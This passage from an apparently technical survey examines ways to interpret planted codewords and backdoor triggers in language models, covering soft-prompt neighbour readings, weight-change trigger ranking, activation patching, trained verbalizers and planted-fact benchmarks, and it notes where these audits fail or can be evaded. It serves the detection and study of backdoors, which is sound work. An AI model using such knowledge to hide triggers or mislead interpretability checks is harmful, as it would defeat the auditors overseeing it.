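If the embedding table is frozen, training doesn't change the neighbours, so the untrained control gives the same answer and any resemblance to the answer key is a coincidence. Training the table too is an intermediate case, because the embedding may move a little while the layers store most of the meaning. The tester can first measure how far the embedding moved by computing ‖E_after − E_before‖.

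A string that the tokenizer splits has no single embedding. "Zarnikol" might enter an existing model as "z", "arn" and "ikol", and the neighbours of "arn" relate only to that fragment. Averaging the three embeddings doesn't solve this, because the model never receives the average, and the average ignores the order of the pieces. The model can combine the pieces only in its hidden states, which this method doesn't examine. The method therefore can't be used on most of the strings that people find in attack logs.

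### Related words and leftover labels

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, trained soft prompts for T5, a family of Google language models, and listed the five vocabulary tokens nearest to each trained vector. The five were closely related, such as "Technology", "technology", "Technologies", "technological" and "technologies", or "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%". The neighbours of random vectors did not form such clusters, and the researchers concluded that the prompts were learning word-like representations.

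That control doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that the clusters were there from the start. Many of the prompts started from the embeddings of real words, and a vector that started on "technology" and hardly moved would have the same cluster around it. The neighbours of the starting vectors would be a stricter baseline.

The same doubt applies to the labels. When a vector started from the name of an output class, that name was often still among its neighbours after training. The name may have stayed because it was useful, or because training didn't move the vector far from where it started. Prompts that started from random numbers give better evidence, because class names also turned up among their neighbours, usually near several vectors at once, and can't have come from the starting values.

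The neighbours still didn't describe a task when read in order. They often included "science", "technology" and "engineering" for a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. About 20% of those questions concern nature or science, and Lester and colleagues suggest that the prompt may prepare the model for a subject area. If so, the reading is partly true, but it would score low against the key "answer yes or no", and it would fit any other task with scientific texts.

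Hambardzumyan, Khachatrian and May (2021), in *WARP*, found even less. They trained prompt vectors for RoBERTa, an older model that fills in blanks, and found none whose neighbours made sense for its task. The neighbours for film reviews include "charms", "sorely" and "smartest", which a reader might connect with reviews, but also "masked", "forums" and "Pae". The prompt for judging grammar started at the placeholder for a blank and moved so little in training that its neighbours were all still that placeholder.

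They also trained a vector for each possible answer, which the model compares with its output instead of comparing words. Some of these were easier to read. The vector for negative reviews was near "defective", the one for positive reviews was near "important", and the one for a contradiction between two sentences was near "Unless". Others were near "470" or fragments of words. An answer vector has to match what the model would write in the blank, which probably ties it more closely to real words than a vector that only has to influence the layers above it.

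### Neighbours that spell out a different task

Even when the neighbours form a sensible sentence, it may be a false explanation. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Prompt Waywardness* by training soft prompts so that their neighbours form an unrelated text.

They used GPT-2 Large, with its weights frozen, and five classification tasks. For each task they tried 62 target texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large collection of text. Each soft prompt started at the embeddings of its target text. Training then minimised

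task loss + γ · (1/L) Σ ‖p_i − e_i‖²,

where p_i is the prompt's i-th vector, e_i is the embedding of the target text's i-th token, and L is the number of tokens. The second term penalises the prompt for leaving the target text, and γ, set to 0.01 in the main experiment, controls how much that matters. For comparison, the researchers trained a prompt of the same length from the same starting point without the penalty. They then replaced every vector by its nearest token and measured the word overlap with the target text. (They chose the nearest token by the dot product u · v, which is the cosine without the division by the lengths.)

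| Task | Accuracy without the penalty | Accuracy with the penalty | Overlap with the unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

The neighbours of one news prompt formed, word for word, an instruction to combine two facts and write down the conclusion. The prompt sorted 89.2% of the news articles correctly. The neighbours of a prompt for sorting film reviews into five classes formed a line of computer code. That prompt's accuracy was 50.5%, about the same as an unrestricted prompt's.

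Khashabi and colleagues also wrote five correct descriptions of each task and trained prompts to stay near them. These prompts were on average 1.6% less accurate than unrestricted prompts, while the prompts near unrelated texts were 1.4% less accurate, so being close to a true description gave no advantage.

This is possible because a nearest-token reading discards a vector's offset from its nearest token. In the two-dimensional example, every vector at an angle between about 63 and 117 degrees has "single" as its nearest neighbour, whatever its length. That region contains infinitely many vectors, and Khashabi and colleagues prove that the same holds for nearest-neighbour readings under any distance metric, apart from degenerate cases. The soft prompt enters below the first layer, so all the later layers can amplify small differences between vectors in the same region. The offset can therefore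 hold everything the prompt gained from training.

The experiment shows that misleading neighbours can exist, but not that they are common. Ordinary training has no penalty that pulls a prompt towards a false description. The effect also depended on having several tokens. With four-token prompts, the overlap with the target text stayed below 60%, whereas with seven or more tokens the restriction reduced accuracy only slightly. The result may therefore not carry over to a codeword with one trained embedding, which is shorter than any prompt in the experiment. However, misleading prompts became easier to train as the models grew. The relative loss of accuracy on two-class film reviews fell from 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% for the largest, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

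Some of the published near misses contain traces of the real task. In a sentence about "passive sheep", one vector's nearest neighbour changed to "terrible", one of the five review classes. The same word appeared in the line of code, where a reader might notice it more readily than in front of "sheep", where it would hardly stand out.

### Why ordinary soft prompts look like gibberish

Without such a penalty, the neighbours are usually unreadable. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, ask whether a reading is faithful to the trained vectors and whether a person can understand it. They report that ordinary soft prompts fail both tests, because the nearest tokens are gibberish and replacing the vectors with them loses the whole gain in performance.

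Token embeddings may be scattered so thinly that a trained vector will usually be far from all of them. Consistent with this, Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues found in *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature* that soft prompts occupy different regions of the embedding space from natural language.

Patel and colleagues searched over real words for prompts that would make a small model classify film reviews. The best five-word prompt was "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly", with 81% accuracy. After they added a small reward for natural-looking text, the search produced "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely", which was not much easier to read and had 71% accuracy.

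The trained vectors do carry information about their task, though. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.1-8B to describe a task from the vectors of a soft prompt. They trained it on thousands of soft prompts for sorting tasks with known labels. On tasks it hadn't seen, its descriptions named 80% of the labels on average. From a prompt for sorting sentences about five kinds of medicine, it correctly named "antiviral", "antibiotic", "analgesic" and "antifungal", but missed "antipyretic" and added "antiseptic".

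Such a translator can learn to use the offsets that a nearest-token reading discards, but it can also write a fluent description that is false. A second version, trained on more varied tasks, was given the soft prompt for sorting film reviews into five classes, but it described the task as sorting sentences into invitations, calls for retweets and general information. Its descriptions still worked better as prompts, on average, than those from InSPEcT, Ramati and colleagues' patching method.

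### Image patches as neighbours

A tester can also search for neighbours among vectors outside the vocabulary. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) trained one to three vectors at a time to help Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images and text, find objects in specialised pictures such as aerial photographs. The researchers then looked for each vector's neighbours among the vocabulary tokens and among image patches, the vectors the model uses to represent small pieces of a picture.

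In one set-up, the question omitted the object's name, so the trained vectors had to stand in for it. The nearest image patches then showed the object. When the question included the name, the nearest patches no longer matched the object, and the vectors seemed to work as general instructions for the task. In both cases, the nearest words stayed close to the space character that the vectors had started from. A tester who searched only the vocabulary would have concluded that the vectors contained nothing about the object.

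The difference between the two set-ups also affects whether an answer key matches the embedding, because training doesn't push a vector to encode information that the prompt already supplies. If every training prompt for "zarnikol" also asked for a short answer, the token's embedding wouldn't need to encode brevity, and an accurate reading of it would not match a key that listed brevity.

The researchers also ran a version of the plug-in test in which they replaced each trained vector with its nearest vocabulary token and measured how well the model found the objects. On six of eight datasets, the model did better than with no added tokens, and the replacement kept about 33% of the improvement from the trained vectors. That figure is inflated because it leaves out the two datasets where the replacement didn't help. Over all eight, the share is about 24%. Substituting an unrelated word would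 show how much of this comes from the neighbour's identity and how much from having an extra token in that position.

A text-only experiment in the same study shows that a high cosine can be as uninformative as a low one. The researchers trained four soft prompts of ten vectors each, two for adding numbers and two for multiplying them. The prompts gave the exact answer 86% to 100% of the time. All 40 vectors had the same nearest neighbour, a rare musical symbol, at a cosine of about 0.80 to 0.82. The neighbour therefore doesn't distinguish addition from multiplication, but someone who looked at only one prompt might have tried to interpret it. When the researchers placed the vectors in front of a list of numbers, as in training, and asked the model about the task, it often named the operation correctly.

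### Ranking tokens by weight change

When the embedding table stays frozen, the planted meaning has to be somewhere in the layers. Khilar's method looks for it there by ranking every vocabulary token according to how strongly the weight change acts on it. For a token k and a group of weight matrices in one layer, the raw score is

s(k) = average over the matrices of ‖ΔW x(k)‖,

where ΔW is the difference between a matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in a trusted one. The vector x(k) is what that matrix normally receives when k is the current token. Khilar obtains it by running the original model on k after five neutral openings, such as "In the year", and averaging.

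The raw score by itself is nearly useless. Any fine-tuning of the same model tends to affect the same tokens most, and the raw scores from two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own normal range,

z(k) = (s(k) − μ(k)) / σ(k),

where μ(k) and σ(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score across comparisons between harmless fine-tunes. To take invented numbers, suppose "the" scores 20, with a normal mean of 19 and a standard deviation of 2, while "ledger" scores 6, with a normal mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5. "The" has the higher raw score, but its z is only 0.5, and the z for "ledger" is 4.

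The method computes z at several places in the early layers and keeps each token's highest value. It then discards punctuation and fragments of fewer than three letters, and returns the remaining token with the highest z. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", which the tokenizer splits into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and a colon, it picked "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

Khilar tested the method on 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. A token from the true trigger ranked first in all 14. The result is more convincing because the scoring formula was fixed before these tests, but the 14 backdoors use only six different triggers, each trained from two or three random seeds. The method can fail when someone who knows how it works hides the trigger from it.

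On the two-part answer key for this model, the method gets credit for part of the trigger phrase and none for the behaviour. The token "ledger" doesn't indicate that the trigger makes the model agree with a user's wrong answer, and the ranking would look much the same if the phrase made the model rhyme. The method is most useful to an investigator who suspects a trigger but doesn't know the string, a case where asking the model has worked badly. The obvious next step after finding a token is to try phrases that contain it and watch what the model does.

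The weights that reveal the trigger also don't have to be the ones that make it work. When Khilar restored every scanned matrix to its original values, the trigger still succeeded 97% of the time. Earlier work on BERT, which Khilar describes, similarly ranked tokens by how far training had moved their embeddings, divided by the logarithm of each word's frequency. Trigger words scored about 0.44 and ordinary words below 0.1. If the embedding table is frozen, every such score is zero. Even when the table has changed, the score measures only how far each embedding moved, not the direction, which neighbour reading tries to interpret.

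## Patching the string's representation into an explanatory prompt

Patching copies one of the string's hidden states into a prompt for describing it. This may reveal a meaning that exists only in the hidden states, which neighbour reading can't find.

### How patching works

The general procedure comes from Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*. For "zarnikol", the steps could be:

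1. Run the model on a source prompt S, such as "Give me a zarnikol answer", and record the hidden state at position i after layer ℓ.
2. Transform this state with a function f, for instance by rescaling it, or leave it unchanged.
3. Run the verbalizer on a target prompt T, such as "The meaning of the word x is", up to layer ℓ*.
4. Replace the state at the placeholder x (position i*) with the transformed one, and let the verbalizer finish the computation and write its answer.

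In symbols, steps 2 and 4 are

h(T, i*, ℓ*) ← f(h(S, i, ℓ)).

The target prompt doesn't contain the string, and the verbalizer can't look back at the source prompt, so any information specific to the source has to come through the copied vector. But the later layers can add to it. If the vector identifies Paris, they can supply facts about Paris that the vector didn't contain. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore claim only that the method shows what the later layers can decode from a state, not that the state stores all of it.

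If a codeword was planted by retraining the weights and the trained model is its own verbalizer, part of the planted meaning may come from the trained layers above the patch. Using the original model as the verbalizer would rule this out, but that model may be unable to interpret a state that only the trained model produces.

For a new token in a frozen model, copying the token's embedding over the placeholder's embedding is the same as typing the token into the question. Patching differs from direct questioning only if the copied state comes from a layer after the embedding or is inserted at one.

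In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) independently developed nearly the same method. They prompted the model to summarise a message made up of five placeholders, and replaced each placeholder with the same hidden state. In Llama-2-70B-Chat, they inserted the state at layer 3, whichever layer it came from. They suppose this works because each layer adds its output to a running total, which would give states from different layers a common format.

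The method was tested on descriptions of events in a text-based game, where the true state of each object was known. The prompt made the model choose between a true and a false state. It chose correctly 60% to 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, and did better with representations from later layers. This was about as accurate as a simple classifier trained on 100 examples.

### Choosing the layer, position and scale

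The same name can have very different descriptions at different layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues ran Vicuna-13B on "Diana, Princess of Wales" and patched the state at the last word:

| Source layer | Description |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | A country in Europe |
| 4 | A title held by female sovereigns or queens consort |
| 5 | A title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales |
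| 6 | Diana, with her dates and her marriage to Prince Charles |

In the first layers, the state at the last position represents little more than "Wales", because the model needs several layers to bring in the earlier words. A tester who takes the representation of "zarnikol" from too early a layer may likewise get a description of "ikol".

Reading too late makes information about the current word harder to extract, because the state in the last layers shifts towards predicting the next one. Ghandeharioun and colleagues offered this explanation after comparing patching with trained classifiers on GPT-J, where nearly all the cases in which patching did worse came from later source layers. The best depth also depends on the verbalizer. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trained one for Qwen3-4B, tested six source layers from 3 to 33, and got the best results around the middle-to-late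 layers.

The target layer matters because a patch changes only the computation above it. If the state enters at layer 15, the placeholder still has its ordinary states in the layers below. Each new word the verbalizer generates can draw on those states, so part of the answer may describe the letter "x". Ghandeharioun and colleagues patched each state into the same layer it came from, and they suggest this effect as a reason why their descriptions of famous people and things got worse after about layer 5. A reader of the blog post *Self-explaining SAE features* noticed that explanations similarly shifted towards letters of the alphabet. Replacing "X" with the tokenizer's symbol for unreadable text made the explanations more consistent.

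The patched representation usually comes from the string's last token, the first point at which the model has seen the whole string. But the model may not use the string until it starts to reply. Even a verbalizer trained to explain representations can miss a secret at most positions. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), explanations named a planted secret word at only 14% to 27% of positions, depending on the model.

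The vector's length, or scale, is perhaps the easiest setting to overlook. *Self-explaining SAE features* patched in features extracted from hidden states, multiplying each by a range of numbers. The model gave many contradictory explanations when the vector was too short, and explanations generic enough to fit almost any word when it was too long.

*Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature in Llama-3.1-8B that responds to code for handling events, such as mouse clicks. Ordinary patching described the feature as a small hill or mound of earth at scale 1, a device that detects and reports an event at scale 2, and a formal meeting at scale 3. All three answers are fluent, but only the second is even partly right. A tester who tried only one scale would not see that the answer depended on the scale.

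*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes a general problem behind these failures: a vector from another context can push the model into internal states unlike those it normally has. The model still writes good sentences when this happens, so a fluent explanation doesn't show that it has used the information in the vector.

With 32 source layers and 32 target layers, there are 1,024 pairs to try, before any choice of position, scale or prompt. Ghandeharioun and colleagues counted an answer as correct if any target layer produced it. By this rule, patching named a company's chief executive 47.8% of the time, compared with 5.0% for a trained classifier, but the classifier had only one attempt per source layer. Li and colleagues used the same rule when they compared patching with a trained verbalizer, which took 2,880 runs over six datasets. Scores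 counted this way should be compared with a control that gets as many attempts as the method.

### When the verbalizer describes what it expects

Even with suitable settings, the verbalizer's learned associations can outweigh the information in the vector. In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran four models on phrases such as "Here is a purple broccoli", then patched the state at "broccoli" into a prompt asking whether the colour of x was green or purple. The models often answered "green". Patching was 12% to 28% less accurate for objects strongly associated with a particular colour than for other objects.

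Their correction compares the patched prompt with one that names the object and has no patch. The recalibrated score of each possible next word is

(1 + α) × (score with the patch) − α × (score without it),

where the scores are the numbers that the model converts into probabilities, and α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose "green" scores 5 and "purple" 4 with the patch, and 6 and 2 without it. With α = 1, the new scores are 4 for "green" and 6 for "purple", so the answer changes to "purple". Averaged over the four models, accuracy on the colour questions rose from 37% to 63%.

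Part of that gain may come from the design of the test. The right answer was always the less expected colour, so any method that pushes the model away from its expectations will tend to score well. If the patch had conveyed nothing and both colours had scored 4, the formula would still have chosen "purple", by 6 to 2. Adding phrases such as "Here is a green broccoli" would show whether the corrected method detects the colour or just avoids the expected one.

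The correction also needs a change for codewords. The colour came from the source prompt, so an unpatched prompt that named the broccoli left the colour out. A codeword's meaning is in the model itself, so a comparison prompt containing "zarnikol" would include the planted meaning too, and subtracting its scores could remove the meaning the tester wants to find. A better comparison would patch in the untrained model's state for "zarnikol", which reflects the same spelling but lacks the planted meaning.

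Chen and colleagues use a related subtraction to find out which words of a description depend on the patch. The relevancy of a word is

P(word | earlier words, patch) − P(word | earlier words, no patch).

If the verbalizer writes "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the vector may have supplied only "Mount Everest", with the rest following as a natural continuation. Relevancy should then be high for the name and low for the rest. But high relevancy doesn't rule out a guess based on the string's spelling. The hidden state for "zarnikol" also represents its spelling, so the verbalizer could guess "medicine" from that, and the word would depend heavily on the patch even if it were wrong.

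*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) separates writing an explanation from checking it. One step proposes candidate concepts, and another computes a vector for each candidate from its text alone and measures how well that vector agrees with the original state, so a fluent candidate doesn't score higher just because the model is likely to write it.

### Soft prompts with known tasks

Soft prompts are one of the few cases where patching has been tested against known trained meanings. In InSPEcT, Ramati and colleagues ran a soft prompt through the model and copied the hidden states of all its vectors into a row of placeholders. The placeholders came after descriptions of several other classification tasks, each with its labels, to encourage the model to write another description of the same kind.

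The experiments used 12 soft prompts for each task, trained on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with lengths from 7 to 56 vectors and versions saved at different stages of training. As a prompt became more accurate at its task, its descriptions included more of the task's labels and shared more words with the reference descriptions. Longer prompts were also easier to describe. The best descriptions included every label and had a word overlap of 0.8 to 0.9.

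The partly trained versions act as a control. The target prompts and the number of placeholders stayed the same, so the improvement must come from what changed in the soft prompt. But the model may still have no representation of the task as a whole. A soft prompt for film reviews has to make "positive" and "negative" more probable, and it may do the same inside a description. The results leave out a fifth task, classifying questions by the type of answer they need, because both accuracy and the quality of the descriptions were low. This exclusion fits the trend but makes the method look more widely successful than it was.

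The results of another experiment are harder to explain by the labels. Ramati and colleagues trained soft prompts to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on a dataset in which certain words give away the answer. They used patching to investigate which features the prompt relied on. Early in training, the giveaway words became more frequent in the outputs, while other common words became slightly rarer. When a giveaway word appeared, the model's predictions also tended to be biased towards the corresponding answer. Patching had revealed a bias that was not part of the task description.

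Kongsomjit and colleagues later ran InSPEcT on Llama-3.1-8B alongside their trained translator. The table shows the share of labels that each method recovered, with the translator version trained only on classification tasks:

| Task | InSPEcT | Translator |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews, five classes | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Subjective or objective | 1.00 | 1.00 |
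| News topics | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Type of answer a question needs | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| New classification tasks | 0 | 0.80 |

The new tasks came from 5,500 that the researchers had generated, each with five closely related labels. InSPEcT recovered none of the labels in the test tasks. It described a prompt that sorted sentences by musical instrument as a choice between Shakespeare and Marlowe, and one about types of medicine as a link to a grammar website.

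The translator recovered most of the labels from the same soft prompts, so the prompts contained the information and patching failed to extract it. The 0.80 figure may overstate how many individual labels the translator decoded, since it could produce "piano" and "violin" after detecting only the topic "musical instruments".

The search for layers probably explains some of the contrast between the old and new tasks. Trying all 1,024 pairs of layers took about 25 minutes per task, and the five standard tasks took about two hours, which suggests a separate search for each. Such a search uses the known labels to help choose the layers, which inflates the score. For the new tasks, a full search would have taken about 95 days, so the researchers searched a subset of the training tasks and then used one pair throughout, from layer 27 to layer 0. This is closer to the situation of someone who doesn't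 know the answer, but a score of exactly zero may also mean that this pair was a poor choice for most tasks.

Kongsomjit and colleagues used the descriptions as prompts for a more varied set of tasks, such as writing questions and judging explanations. The soft prompts scored about 0.7 on average, measured by word overlap with the correct outputs. The translator's descriptions scored 0.22, about 32% of the soft prompts' score, and InSPEcT's reached 13% of it. The researchers sampled ten descriptions per task, picked the one that did best on training examples, and scored it on other examples so that a lucky pick would not inflate the result.

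The 32% could understate or overstate how much of the meaning the translator recovered. Correct task descriptions scored only about 0.2 on the training tasks, so a perfect explanation might not have done much better. Part of a soft prompt's advantage comes from format details that a description leaves out. But even an uninformative prompt scores something, and the percentages don't subtract this. Of the translator's descriptions, 84% did at least as well as a generic instruction to predict the output, compared with 47% of InSPEcT's. On GPT-4o-mini, which wasn't used in training, the translator's descriptions worked better than on Llama, while InSPEcT's did worse than the generic instruction.

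*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* shows how much such a baseline can matter. The researchers had a vision-language model describe objects in images with a soft prompt active, then condensed the descriptions into an ordinary prompt. That prompt scored 12.5 out of 100 on a standard measure of object detection. The same procedure without the soft prompt scored 12.2, so nearly all of the result came from the procedure. The soft prompt helped mainly with aerial images, where it added 4.1 points. When asked directly what the trained vectors meant, the model usually treated them as the space character they had started from.

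### Training a small adapter

Pepper and colleagues kept the model frozen and trained only the function f that transforms the vector before it enters the prompt. Their simplest version is

f(h) = αh + b,

where α is a single number and b is a vector added to every input. For Llama-3.1-8B this amounts to 4,097 trained numbers. The training data were vectors with known labels. The researchers put f(h) in place of the placeholder's embedding and adjusted α and b to make the label more probable as the answer.

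One test used prompts of the form "Tell me about [topic]" for about 50,000 Wikipedia topics. The researchers took the state at the end of each prompt and subtracted the average state over all topics. They checked whether the generated description was closer to the right topic than to any other. With six scales to choose from, ordinary patching succeeded for 1.3% of the topics it was tested on, the simple adapter for 79.4%, and an adapter that multiplies h by a full matrix for 93.7%.

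When the team trained adapters on features extracted from hidden states, the added vector b accounted for about 85% of the reduction in loss on held-out data. Because b is the same for every input, it can't contain the meaning of any particular one. Given a vector of zeros, the adapter produces generic descriptions in the style of its training labels. Ordinary patching therefore seems to fail largely because the model doesn't treat the inserted vector as something to describe.

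The simple adapter has an advantage in testing codewords because it changes every vector in the same way. If it produces different descriptions for two codewords, the difference has to come from their vectors or from chance in the sampling. Its weakness is that training biases it toward the kind of answer found in its training data. The full-matrix adapter trained on Wikipedia topics did worse on extracted features than ordinary patching. An adapter trained only on topics might describe "reply in one sentence" as a subject such as grammar. Training pairs made from other codewords with known instructions would be a better match.

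The adapters also helped on a task where the answer was missing from the text. Asked to complete "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", the model answers "Athens" without mentioning Plato. Pepper and colleagues looked for the unstated name in 500 such questions. They generated ten descriptions for every layer and position, and counted a question as a success if any description mentioned the name. Ordinary patching succeeded on 56% of the questions and an adapter on 91%. But in the questions where both methods succeeded, the name appeared in only 4.3% of the adapter's descriptions and 0.4% of those from ordinary patching. Someone who didn't already know the answer would have to pick "Plato" out of many other descriptions.

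Training can make a verbalizer less dependent on the exact settings. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) varied the prompt's wording, the tokens that received the vector and how the vector was combined with the existing states, and accuracy changed only modestly. Activation oracles also rely on training, but their training changes the verbalizer's own weights.

### Whether the state contains the meaning

When patching gives a wrong description, the verbalizer may have misread the state, or the state may not have contained the meaning. Two studies of a planted trigger help separate these cases. Both used Gaperon, a family of French and English models whose developers planted a three-word Latin phrase during the original training. This phrase makes the model switch from English to French, and a second phrase makes it switch to German.

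In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads involved in the trigger's effect. Attention heads are the components that bring information from earlier positions to the current one. They ran the models on invented Latin phrases, replaced one head's output with its average output after the real trigger, and measured how much more probable a French or German continuation became. They then searched for the heads that matter when the preceding text is really in French or German.

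In each case, Lasnier and colleagues took the ten heads with the largest effects. The two sets shared three to six heads. Dividing the number of shared heads by the number of distinct heads across both sets gives 0.18 to 0.43, whereas two random sets of ten would average less than 0.01. They conclude that the trigger takes over parts of the model that already control the output language.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. At each layer they trained a probe, a simple classifier that tells French from English by the hidden state. The probes identified ordinary French at every layer, but from layer 17 to layer 26 they classified the state at the trigger's last token as English. Corrupting that one state at any single layer still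 removed almost all of the switch to French, so the state carried the information needed for French in a form the probes didn't detect.

The findings are largely compatible because they concern different depths. The three heads that stand out as shared for French in the 8-billion-parameter model are in layers 27 and 30, just after the layers where the probes read English. The trigger could pass through the middle of the model in its own format and reach the ordinary language components near the end. Both studies also find that the trigger forms in the early layers.

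They differ more on how much the shared heads contribute. Kulumba and colleagues attribute about 62% of the effect to the last layer's feed-forward block, which processes each position separately and isn't an attention head. Lasnier and colleagues found that disabling the shared heads barely affected French in the two larger models but did affect German. The French trigger thus seems to use heads that aren't strictly necessary for its effect, so "hijack" may be too strong a word for it.

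The probes' failure is real, but the geometric explanation for it is also uncertain. Kulumba and colleagues describe the hidden format as orthogonal (at right angles) to the model's usual direction for French. But they found no stable direction for French in layers 16 to 29, so there was nothing definite for the signal to be orthogonal to.

For patching, the more useful result is a test of whether a state contains the trigger at all. Kulumba and colleagues copied the last token's state from a run with the intact trigger into a run with a corrupted one, and calculated

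recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (intact − corrupted),

where each term is the model's preference for French words over English ones. Recovery rose mainly between layers 3 and 7. Before that, the last token hadn't yet gathered enough information from the other eight. A verbalizer given its state from layer 1 couldn't describe the trigger, however well it was trained.

Rearranging the phrase also showed that the model had learned something broader than the exact wording. Four of the five other word orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the fifth, complete reversal, worked 70% of the time. An explanation that ignored word order would therefore be more accurate than an answer key that required it.

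A tester could run the same check on "zarnikol" by copying its hidden state into a request that has an unrelated word in the same position, and seeing whether the reply becomes shorter. If it does, the state contains enough to cause the planted behaviour, so a wrong description is the verbalizer's failure. If the reply stays long whichever layer is patched, the meaning may be spread over several positions, or the model may compute it only when it begins to answer.

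A state that passes this check could still be hard to put into words. Both studies measured whether the model produced French, which it could do without representing the idea "switch to French". Patching such a state into "The meaning of the word x is" might make the verbalizer continue in French without explaining why.

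## Tests with invented people and edited facts

A personal name is a useful test string because a model will guess things from it. Even without any facts about Mohammad Aziz, a model will tend to link the name with Pakistan, biryani and cricket. Researchers can plant facts that agree or conflict with this guess. If the planted country is Pakistan, a verbalizer that answers "Pakistan" may have read it from the hidden state or guessed it from the name. Planting France instead makes the two distinguishable, because reading the hidden state would give "France" and guessing from the name would give "Pakistan".

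Li and colleagues used this contrast to test whether a verbalizer's answers reflect the studied model's knowledge or the verbalizer's own. In one method, patching, the studied model served as its own verbalizer and received only the hidden state at the last token. The other method used a trained verbalizer, a copy of the model fine-tuned to answer questions about hidden states, which received the states of all the input tokens from one layer.

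### A baseline that sees only the text

Before planting any facts, Li and colleagues re-examined a benchmark from earlier work on verbalizers. The studied model reads a short text that mentions something such as a country, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency from the hidden states. Other questions cover the sport an athlete plays or the company that makes a product. As a baseline, the researchers gave the model the text and the question in an ordinary prompt, without hidden states. The table shows the average share of correct answers over six kinds of question.

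| Model | Trained verbalizer | Patching | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

The trained verbalizer beat the baseline on some questions, such as athletes' sports on Llama (0.84 against 0.76), but not on average. The scoring put the baseline at a disadvantage because an answer counted only if it appeared in the first 20 tokens, and a chat model that answers from text often takes longer to give its answer. Patching gave unstable results. Its Llama average rose to 0.49 when the researchers ran the same tests one after another instead of in parallel, but stayed below the baseline.

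A verbalizer that recognises "New Zealand" in the hidden states can supply "dollar" from its own knowledge. To test whether the states contain enough information for this, Li and colleagues trained another model to rebuild the input text from them. It recovered the text almost word for word when given the states at all positions. An ordinary Llama model that answered from the rebuilt text averaged 0.64, the same as the trained verbalizer. Text rebuilt from a single state kept its structure but often got names wrong. For example, a team's move to Pizza Hut Park became a move to the Emirates Stadium.

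This means that a high score on this benchmark can't show that a verbalizer has extracted any information beyond the text, though it doesn't prove that the trained verbalizer works by rebuilding the text.

### PersonaQA

Li and colleagues then built PersonaQA, a set of 72 invented people. Each person has a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews about each person. The researchers fine-tuned the studied model on these texts but did not give them to the verbalizer. To obtain the hidden states, they gave the studied model the sentence "My name is Mohammad Aziz", which contains none of the planted facts. The verbalizer then had to complete phrases such as "The country of origin for x".

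There are three versions:

- **Fitting facts.** A language model chose facts to suit each name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket.
- **Shuffled facts.** The researchers redistributed the same facts among the people, and Aziz now comes from France and likes skiing.
- **Invented facts.** Both the names and the facts are made up. Thexyx Wyryx comes from Lumina and eats Braiseroast.

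These are the shares of correct answers on Llama for the versions with real-world facts:

| Attribute | Fitting: text only | Fitting: patching | Fitting: trained verbalizer | Shuffled: text only | Shuffled: patching | Shuffled: trained verbalizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Food | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Drink | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
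| Music | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Sport | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Board game | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.01 |

With invented facts, every method scored 0.00 on every attribute. The trained verbalizer's score for country fell from 0.72 to 0.03 to 0.00 as the name became a worse guide to the answer, and on Ministral it fell from 1.00 to 0.01 to 0.00. A tester who had run only the version with fitting facts on Ministral would have seen the verbalizer get every country right and clearly beat the text-only baseline.

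Patching's higher scores on shuffled sports and board games, 0.24 and 0.27, are mostly what repeated guessing would produce. Patching had 32 attempts at each answer, one for each target layer, and there are few common sports to choose from. When the researchers also gave a text-only model 32 attempts, it scored 0.19 on both attributes.

### Answers that fit the wrong facts

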